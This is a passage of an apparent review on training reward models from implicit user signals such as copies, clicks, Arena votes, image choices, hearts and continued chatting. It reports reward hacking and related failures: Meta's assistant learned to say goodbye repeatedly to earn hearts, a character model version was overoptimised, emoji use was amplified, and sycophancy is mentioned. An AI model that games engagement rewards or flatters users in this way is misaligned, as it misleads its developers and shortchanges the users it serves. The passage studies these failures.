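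With copying, even the negative ratings are missing. A missing copy is as ambiguous as a missing click. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. They treat a copy as the result of two conditions: the user is satisfied, with probability s, and is inclined to act on it, with probability t. If there is no copy, the chance that the user was satisfied is

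P(satisfied, given no copy) = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

If s is 0.7 and t is 0.2, as they might be in casual conversation, a missing copy lowers the estimate only from 70% to 65%. For a factual question with the same s but t at 0.8, the estimate falls to 32%. Treating every uncopied reply as a failure would put the estimate at zero in both cases.

Their method, ImplicitRM, learns s and t together and uses them to weigh each missing copy. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the data alone cannot confirm that they are, because a copying rate of 14% fits s = 0.7 and t = 0.2 just as well as s = 0.2 and t = 0.7. They report more accurate reward models, but they tested the method on existing ratings with simulated response rates, not on real copies.

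### Answers that nobody saw

Users can react only to the outputs a product shows them. If a model never gives short answers, its logs contain no evidence about how users would react to one. Inverse weighting cannot correct this because an unseen answer has a response rate of zero, so its weight would be 1/0.

In the *WildFeedback* pairs, the user complained about the rejected answer but never saw the chosen one, so the claim that the user would prefer the chosen answer rests on GPT-4's reading of the complaint. The mouse-based reward model needs a record of someone reading an answer before it can score it, so developers would have to show users new outputs in every round of training. A text-based reward model can score new outputs straight away.

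One solution is to show some users answers that the product would not normally choose. If a developer did this for 1% of a million replies and users rated 1.8% of them, it would collect 180 ratings. The other 9,820 replies would give users answers that the developer expected to be worse, without producing any ratings. Paid raters can judge any answer, including one too risky to show to the public.

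### What people click and what they say they want

Recommender systems learned from clicks long before chatbots existed, and research on them shows how far behaviour can depart from stated preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Participants saw both sets of tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

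According to the version published in 2025, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but this measure did not reflect their lower ratings of political tweets.

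Stated preferences are also biased. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a different result.

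Some kinds of engagement match people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values in autumn 2024. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Users' own values correlated moderately with those in the posts, at 0.30 on average, but their correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

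Likes and reposts also matched users' values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this explanation, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

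This agrees with Pang's finding that predicting any reply made BlenderBot more controversial without making it better. The size of the gap may be different for chatbots, though. People argue with posts on a social network, but they often reply to a chatbot because their task is unfinished.

### The cost of cheap signals

Developers pay almost nothing for a single click, but they need a large product to collect enough clicks. If users rate 2% of replies, collecting 100,000 ratings takes five million replies. An A/B test needs about 75,000 users in each group to detect a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 1.8% to 2.0%, assuming the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change. Developers also have to extract written feedback from conversations. Shi's group obtained 20,281 pairs from conversations containing 628,467 messages.

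Companies with popular chatbots have an advantage because outside researchers depend on public logs, which quickly become outdated. Liu and colleagues note that logs for newer models are scarce, and just over half of their LMSYS conversations came from Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023. The WildChat team had to pay for its users' access to GPT models.

Collecting feedback from user behaviour can also harm users. Every A/B test gives at least one group the worse version, and those users may not know they are in an experiment. Chats can contain personal details, which a model trained on them may later reveal. Someone who pauses over a reply does not expect the pause to become training data. Chang's group obtained their workers' consent and did not store video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission.

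Consent is clearest when people know what data they are giving, as when OpenAI notified its InstructGPT customers or WildChat offered free access in exchange for conversations. Someone who agrees to share the text of a chat has not necessarily agreed to share their mouse movements or reading time.

Consent also affects who appears in the data. People who accept free access in exchange for their chats may have less confidential information to protect than those who refuse. If doctors and lawyers keep their conversations private, the logs will contain few medical and legal questions from professionals, and a developer who wants feedback on answers to such questions will have to pay for it.

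## Votes and choices on public comparison sites and image platforms

Many people compare models' outputs deliberately but without pay. Some want free access to expensive models, some enjoy making the comparisons, and others need the output they choose. Like hired raters, they give explicit feedback, but usually on outputs they requested for themselves.

### From a vote to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because so many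 different people would not apply one grading scale consistently.

The operators filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, then fit the Bradley-Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer. On the published scale, which follows chess ratings, a model that leads by 50 points should win 57% of comparisons, and one that leads by 100 should win 64%. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the operators weight each vote by the inverse of the pair's chance of appearing. Developers correct for uneven response rates in the same way, but here the operators know the probabilities because they set them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that the assumption of one score per model fails for some pairs.

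By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Two years later, LMArena (2026), the company that now runs the site, claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month in a funding announcement.

### What happens to the votes

Visitors must agree to the public release of their data before they use the site. In September 2026, the latest public release still consisted of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). It contains no demographic information, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to group voters by the language of their prompts to compare them.

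Model developers get more data. A company that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while other developers could request 20% of the data involving their models, including votes. LMArena has also sold evaluations since September 2025, and says OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

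Developers can train models on the votes as preference data, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models, or on the prompts and answers as examples to imitate.

### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena. The paper found that some companies had tested many unnamed variants of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

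Choosing the highest-scoring of several model variants favours those with lucky scores. If 27 identical models each had a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the error, and scoring the chosen model again using only new votes would remove the advantage from luck. But if voters really like some variants more than others, choosing the favourite brings a lasting gain.

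In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena rejected the simulation in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* because the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

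Singh's group also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. The operators replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits random differences of this kind. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. One trial of each kind is too few to show how large the effect usually is.

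The study also found that access to data was unequal. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for users. It also objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open-source models and gave a figure of 40.9% for all open models. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the study's figures of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

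Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Cohere model on three mixtures of examples to find out how useful the data is. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
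| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena points out that no human voted in this test. Rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on Arena, but they may not for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment does show that Arena data can improve performance on Arena's kind of prompt without improving general knowledge. Old prompts also help to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

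The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to about three private variants at a time. LMArena instead promised to state publicly that any company may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be provisional until that model received 2,000 new votes.

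### The Llama 4 submission

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. That version ranked second, but it was not the one developers could download. Tech Edition (2025), citing Meta's website, reported that the company had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality".

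LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also tightened its rules, which had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

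The gap between the two versions shows how much tuning can change a model's rank, but it is unclear how much of the change came from emoticons and formatting because the answers may also have differed in content.

### Adjusting for style

The operators had begun to measure the influence of style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the ranking formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the adjusted formula is

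P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γz), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The fit estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' scores. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes 300 tokens and the other 100, so z is 0.5. If γ is 1, the longer answer wins 62% of the time. The ordinary formula would put the wordier model 87 points ahead, while the adjusted one would give both the same score.

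With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the analysis to emoji and emotional tone.

Adjusting the ranking for length can also remove credit for quality. An answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the formula can then attribute some of its quality to length. The adjustment changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes has to correct for length separately.

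### Choosing images on Pick-a-Pic

Arena also ranks image generators, but *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that collecting fresh votes for each new result is too slow for everyday development. A reward model trained on stored choices can score images without new votes.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web application to collect users' choices between generated images. A user typed a prompt, received two images and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. Users had a reason to choose carefully because the application kept the image they picked. The researchers recruited people through social media, required a Gmail or Discord account, and banned users who judged implausibly fast. They collected 968,965 judgments from 6,394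 people.

The reward model PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on 583,747 of these examples. When it selected the best of 100 images for a prompt, people preferred its choice to an ordinary output of the same generator 71.4% of the time. It sometimes scored an attractive image above one that followed the prompt more closely.

The researchers also compared PickScore with FID, the measure of resemblance that GAN-RM's developers used. When people ranked images from nine generator settings, PickScore's ranking of the settings correlated with theirs at 0.917 and FID's at −0.900. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that people prefer images more vivid than the ordinary photographs used as the reference. In this case, rewarding a generator for resembling real photographs would have pushed it away from what people preferred.

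*FestDPO* (2026) used a later version of the dataset, with 851,293 pairs, to train image generators. Because the records carry anonymous user identifiers, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could train personal reward models for the 631 most active users and test them on choices left out of training.

### Reuse as a preference signal

Members of Picsart, an image-editing platform, can edit images that others have shared, which the company calls remixing. *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) treated remixes as votes. This feedback is implicit, since members only want material for their own work.

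Remix counts depend heavily on exposure. If 2% of viewers would remix an image, 50,000 views lead to about 1,000 remixes and 500 views to about ten. An image with no remixes may have had too few viewers. At the same 2% rate, an image has a 67% chance of no remixes after 20 views, but less than a 2% chance after 200.

The researchers labelled an image popular if its remix count over ten months was in the top 1%, or if one of 174 influential members had remixed it. They labelled an image unpopular only if it had no remixes and had passed the number of views by which 99% of the remixed images from the same prompts had received their first remix. Each training pair contained a popular and an unpopular image for the same prompt, so the topic could not explain the difference in popularity. All the images appeared under Picsart's own profile, which removed the effect of their creators' followings.

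These steps protect the unpopular label better than the popular one. An image could still reach the top 1% because Picsart showed it more often, or because early remixes brought it more viewers. Dividing remixes by views would reduce this problem, but people who find an image through search may be more likely to reuse it than people who scroll past it.

Who uses the platform also affects the data. The most active 10% of users made about 40% of the remixes, and the influencer rule gives a few people extra weight. Prompts concerned backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion more often than those in Pick-a-Pic did. A plain background may attract remixes because it is easy to build on, even if people don't find it attractive. An existing model of visual appeal identified the popular image in only 55.3% of pairs, and CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt did so in 51.9%, close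 to chance.

Isajanyan and colleagues then used their reward model to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. They evaluated the new model's images with automated scores, without human judges. On general prompts, PickScore rated these images higher 67.8% of the time, but CLIP rated them as the better match for the prompt only 43.8% of the time, perhaps because members will accept a looser match in an image they can edit.

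### Volunteers and hired raters compared

Volunteers who write their own prompts know what they wanted. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict Pick-a-Pic users' choices from the prompt and images alone. These outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guesses and 70.5% for PickScore. They may have judged images just as well as the users, but they didn't know what the user had in mind beyond a short prompt, and hired raters usually don't either.

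Isajanyan's group tested four reward models on Picsart's data, which allows a rough comparison between sources.

| Reward model | Whose judgments it learned from | Image pairs | Correct on Picsart pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 57 hired annotators | 798,000 | 59.4% |
| ImageReward | 24 hired annotators | 137,000 | 60.5% |
| PickScore | 6,400 Pick-a-Pic users | 615,000 | 62.6% |
| Social Reward | 1.5 million Picsart users | 3 million | 69.7% |

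Social Reward's lead is unsurprising, because its training data came from the same platform as the test. PickScore's small advantage over the two models trained on hired annotators' judgments fits the idea that users' choices better predict what other users prefer. But the models also differ in design and prompts, so the source of the judgments may not explain this advantage.

For text, Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between Arena votes and expert raters. Votes that agree with experts on average can still have particular weaknesses. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured supportive answers to invalid moral claims much more strongly than HH-RLHF's crowd workers did. The two groups saw different prompts and models, so the gap may not come from the voters alone.

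Hired raters are better suited than visitors to public sites to covering chosen topics and groups. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *SciArena* (2025) is a comparison site for questions about scientific literature. Its developers considered the general public inadequate for their purpose and gathered their first 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications.

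Opening a site to everyone does not produce a representative group. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a two-week arena for Basque speakers that drew about 1,680 participants and offered prizes for activity. Unlike Arena, the Basque arena recorded participants' education and fluency, and most had a degree and spoke Basque very well. The organisers could therefore see which groups were underrepresented, and a developer with a budget could have hired people from those groups.

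A developer also cannot make volunteers check facts or finish long tasks. Arena has limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words, too few for most questions that include a full contract or a long report.

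## Chat systems trained on user reactions and continued use

People who talk to a chatbot for companionship or entertainment rarely see two answers side by side. Companies that run these chatbots have instead trained models on what users do after a reply, such as sending another message, asking for a new reply or leaving a heart.

### Longer chats at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on Chai, an app whose characters play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. A 6-billion-parameter model drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that a reward model scored highest. The labels in the training data came from users' behaviour rather than from annotators. A reply counted as good if the user kept chatting, or if the user did not ask the app to regenerate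 it.

The company gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to users without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of chats | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users normally came back on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to 13%. The reward for continuing produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention, so chat length was a poor guide even to the company's own commercial goal. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

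Deliberate ratings helped less. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened chats by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. A one-second delay before each reply shortened chats by 3%, so chat length depends on more than the text. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether longer chats left people better off.

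### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on a much rarer signal, the hearts that users give to about 0.1% of its messages. They chose hearts because the product is large enough to collect many of them, their meaning is clear, and users who leave them tend to keep using the assistant.

The evidence for the last point comes from a logistic regression, which estimated how different factors related to the odds that a user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, ahead of thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative link. But users who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and return, in which case a model that receives more hearts would not necessarily keep users longer.

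The reward model was trained on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts. In real use, 0.1% of messages get a heart, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. Raising the share of hearts to 10% in the training data gives the classifier more positive examples, but it also inflates the predictions. The odds of a heart are 111 times higher in the training data (1 to 9) than in real use (1 to 999), so a raw prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The order of the replies stays the same, and only the order matters when a developer picks the best of several.

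On later conversations, the classifier scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. The two messages come from different chats, so part of this accuracy could come from recognising affectionate conversations instead of good replies. Han and colleagues tested whether single labels can replace pairs by splitting up Anthropic's pairwise data and keeping one answer from each pair. Accuracy at ranking answers fell by only about 3%. However, the test leaves out the main difficulty, which is that some real conversations attract far more hearts than others, because every prompt in the test was equally likely to get a good or a bad label.

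The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 for all three, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
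| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention. They also overstate the certainty of the smaller gain, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent evidence even though one user can leave many hearts. If these repeated hearts raised the variance by 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant even after an eightfold increase in variance.

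The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If the difference were the same on every prompt, the version without the heart reward would win about 56% of comparisons at a difference of 0.25 and about 52% at a difference of 0.07.

The highest weight on hearts produced about 280 more hearts and 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million messages. Users often leave a heart when a pleasant chat ends, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the policy learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one chat, a user typed gibberish and the most heavily optimised version said goodbye turn after turn. Both Chai and Meta had taken their signal as a sign that users were satisfied,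 but Chai's reward lengthened conversations and Meta's pushed the model to end them.

Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at separating factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced these penalties, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

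The way Han and colleagues combined the rewards may have made the goodbyes more likely. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that were scored for hearts. They suggest, but did not test, counting the heart reward only when helpfulness is high, much as VARL rewards resemblance to human work only in correct answers.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

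Meta's next report on the subject, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gives user signals a much smaller role. It describes the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions of the model before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the following spring.

Work on each version starts with conversations from the previous one. The team removes chats that fail privacy and safety filters and thins out near-duplicates. It limits any one character to 3% of the sample and reserves at least 10% for the start of conversations. Annotators see the character's description, the chat so far and alternative replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In a separate task, they gently provoke a character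 to see whether it keeps to its description.

The team trains a preference model on the rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trains separate models on logs of user behaviour to predict signals such as a thumbs-up. It then samples several replies to each prompt, keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold, and fine-tunes the chat model on the replies it kept. It uses direct preference optimisation to make urgent fixes to safety and style, and reinforcement learning to raise the preference score further. If the new version passes offline checks, typically about 10% of users receive it for seven days while another 10% keep the old one.

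Meta judges the result by two engagement metrics:

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

Someone who talks to a character on two of seven days adds 2/7, or 0.29, to the breadth average. Activity can be the number of messages a person sends. Meta publishes only the percentage changes, not the starting levels. The table gives these changes for the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often the preference model ranked the new version's replies above the old version's. Internal traffic comes from people who test the model, such as data vendors and researchers.

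| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
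| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but by their figures only six did, since version 8 lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than the margin of error.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out everyone who did not use the characters during the test. Suppose 50 people send 10 messages each and 50 others send 50 each, for an average of 30. If a new version drives away 20 of the lighter users, the remaining 80 people send 35 on average. Depth rises by 17%, although nobody sends more messages and the total falls from 3,000 to 2,800. Breadth would normally fall if light users left, but it rose for versions 11, 13 and 14, so such a loss is unlikely to explain their large gains in depth.

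Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model. Version 10 could also send images without being asked, and Meta attributes that version's further 2.1% gain to this and other changes.

The team also tested whether newer prompts improved reinforcement learning. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained with prompts from conversations with either the latest version or older versions. The latest prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Preference models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the rankings in that batch but only 57.2% in October's.

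The choice of prompts can also distort training. When the team picked prompts with the lowest average reward to find weaknesses, role-play and romance appeared at four times their normal share. Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within one prompt, and long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality. The team therefore chose prompts whose replies varied most in score.

### Why annotators remained the main judges

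Meta asked paid annotators which reply was more engaging, a quality that user behaviour is often assumed to reveal, rather than which was more accurate or generally helpful. Nie and colleagues made these rankings the main reward because they could control what went into them, whereas user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They could, for example, leave out pairs whose replies differed greatly in length or number of emoji, which stopped the preference model from relying on those features.

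The team built models of five signals: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only the predictions of another message and a thumbs-up, and only to help select replies for fine-tuning. Both tended to be higher for the same model versions that the preference model scored highly. But the team found four biases that made user signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

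When a request is vague, a good reply may be a clarifying question. Users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the question gets no credit and the reward model learns to score a long guess higher than a clarifying question.

**Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night. This pattern explains the goodbyes on Meta AI, and Nie and colleagues compare it to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

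The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users approved of 5% of romantic replies and 1% of images, a reward model could predict approval fairly well by detecting romance, regardless of the reply's quality. It might then score a reply higher for turning an ordinary chat romantic.

A user who enjoyed a joke in one message may also reward the next. The reward model then relies on the mood of the conversation and gives too little weight to the latest reply.

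Despite these biases, user signals may still be useful for choosing among replies that the model has already written. This limits how far the model can exploit an error, whereas reinforcement learning can move it towards replies it would rarely have produced. The evidence Meta published for the four biases is also thin, because Meta describes the study behind them as small and gives no figures for any of them.

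MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained a role-play model directly on explicit and implicit feedback from its products, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). It first used causal inference and compared similar groups of interactions to remove biases. It also monitored the variety of the model's output for signs of reward hacking. The description of this method includes no results showing whether the corrections worked.

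Slingshot AI, which runs a mental health chatbot called Ash, combined many user signals in one reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things about a user's later behaviour, such as voicing an insight, complaining or returning within a few days. They chose weights by hand for 26 of them. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by this mixture raised predicted retention by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a reward based only on returning. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a single reply hardly changes the chance that a user returns days later, so predictions of returning barely differed between candidate replies.

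Rewarding agreement alone achieved almost as much as the mixture (1.47 points), but users revealed less about themselves. Rewarding long user messages led users to show more signs of distress. The mixture had different effects under reinforcement learning than when it only selected replies. The average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without saying much more, and simulated users complained more often. This supports Meta's caution about using such signals as direct rewards, although all these results come from simulated users and a second model's predictions.

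### Version 12

Meta overoptimised version 12 even though it used annotators' rankings. On user traffic, the preference model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, but on internal traffic the rate was only 43.7%. Real users were no more likely to use the characters, and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had adapted too closely to the conversations used to train the reward model. Gao's group had measured the same pattern with artificial raters. In response, Meta's team limited the win rate to 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and treated a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning.

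The paper's data give little support to the 65% limit. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic and produced the two largest gains in breadth. Version 14 did so after the limit was set, although the paper claims that all later versions respected it. The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Still, one failure is not enough to establish a threshold for either measure.

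### Three annotators and hidden emoji

The team had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies from user traffic to test whether several opinions per pair were worth paying for. It then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every judgment including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The table shows how often the models that score each reply separately predicted the annotators' choices.

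| Training data | Accuracy against one random judgment | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgments | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgment per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One judgment per pair was enough for training and cost a third as much as three. Agreement between judgments mattered much more for testing. Most of the trained models appeared to have learned nothing when tested against single judgments, but testing on pairs where all the judgments agreed showed a gain of about four points. A developer could therefore buy single judgments for training and repeated ones for a smaller test set.

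Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold for factual questions. Unanimous pairs are also easier, and three annotators can share a bias. The experiment measured how well the models predicted annotators' choices but did not check whether users preferred the same replies.

In the emoji experiment, the researchers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them during reinforcement learning, so it could not reward emoji directly. After 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers concluded that the chat model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, although this kind of fault is usually blamed on the reward model.

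Copying can explain why emoji appear but does not fully explain why they became more common. Emoji often accompany cheerful wording, so if the reward model scored such wording higher, training would also favour replies with emoji. A second run with emoji removed from the conversation history would help separate the two explanations. The team started removing overused phrases such as "OMG" from its prompts and fine-tuning data, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

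Annotators' data can also be biased. Meta's reward model gave English replies higher scores even when users wrote in Hindi. After Meta collected extra preference pairs and examples to correct this, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult tests.

### What a rise in engagement shows

Because Meta assigned users at random, its A/B tests are good evidence that several versions of the characters made people use them more during the test week. They are weaker evidence of lasting effects, because a new personality may interest people for only a few days, and a seven-day test cannot distinguish this novelty from a permanent change.

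Multiplying the eight reported changes gives total gains of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but only if every gain lasts. Choosing the best-scoring changes can also inflate such totals, because some score well by luck. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran eight rounds of A/B tests on Ash's instructions and kept the best candidate each time. The measured gains in next-day retention multiplied to 29.4%, but fell to 13.2% after correcting for this bias. Meta published its failures along with its successes, which reduces the bias, but it also tested other promising changes, and choosing among them could favour lucky results in the same way.

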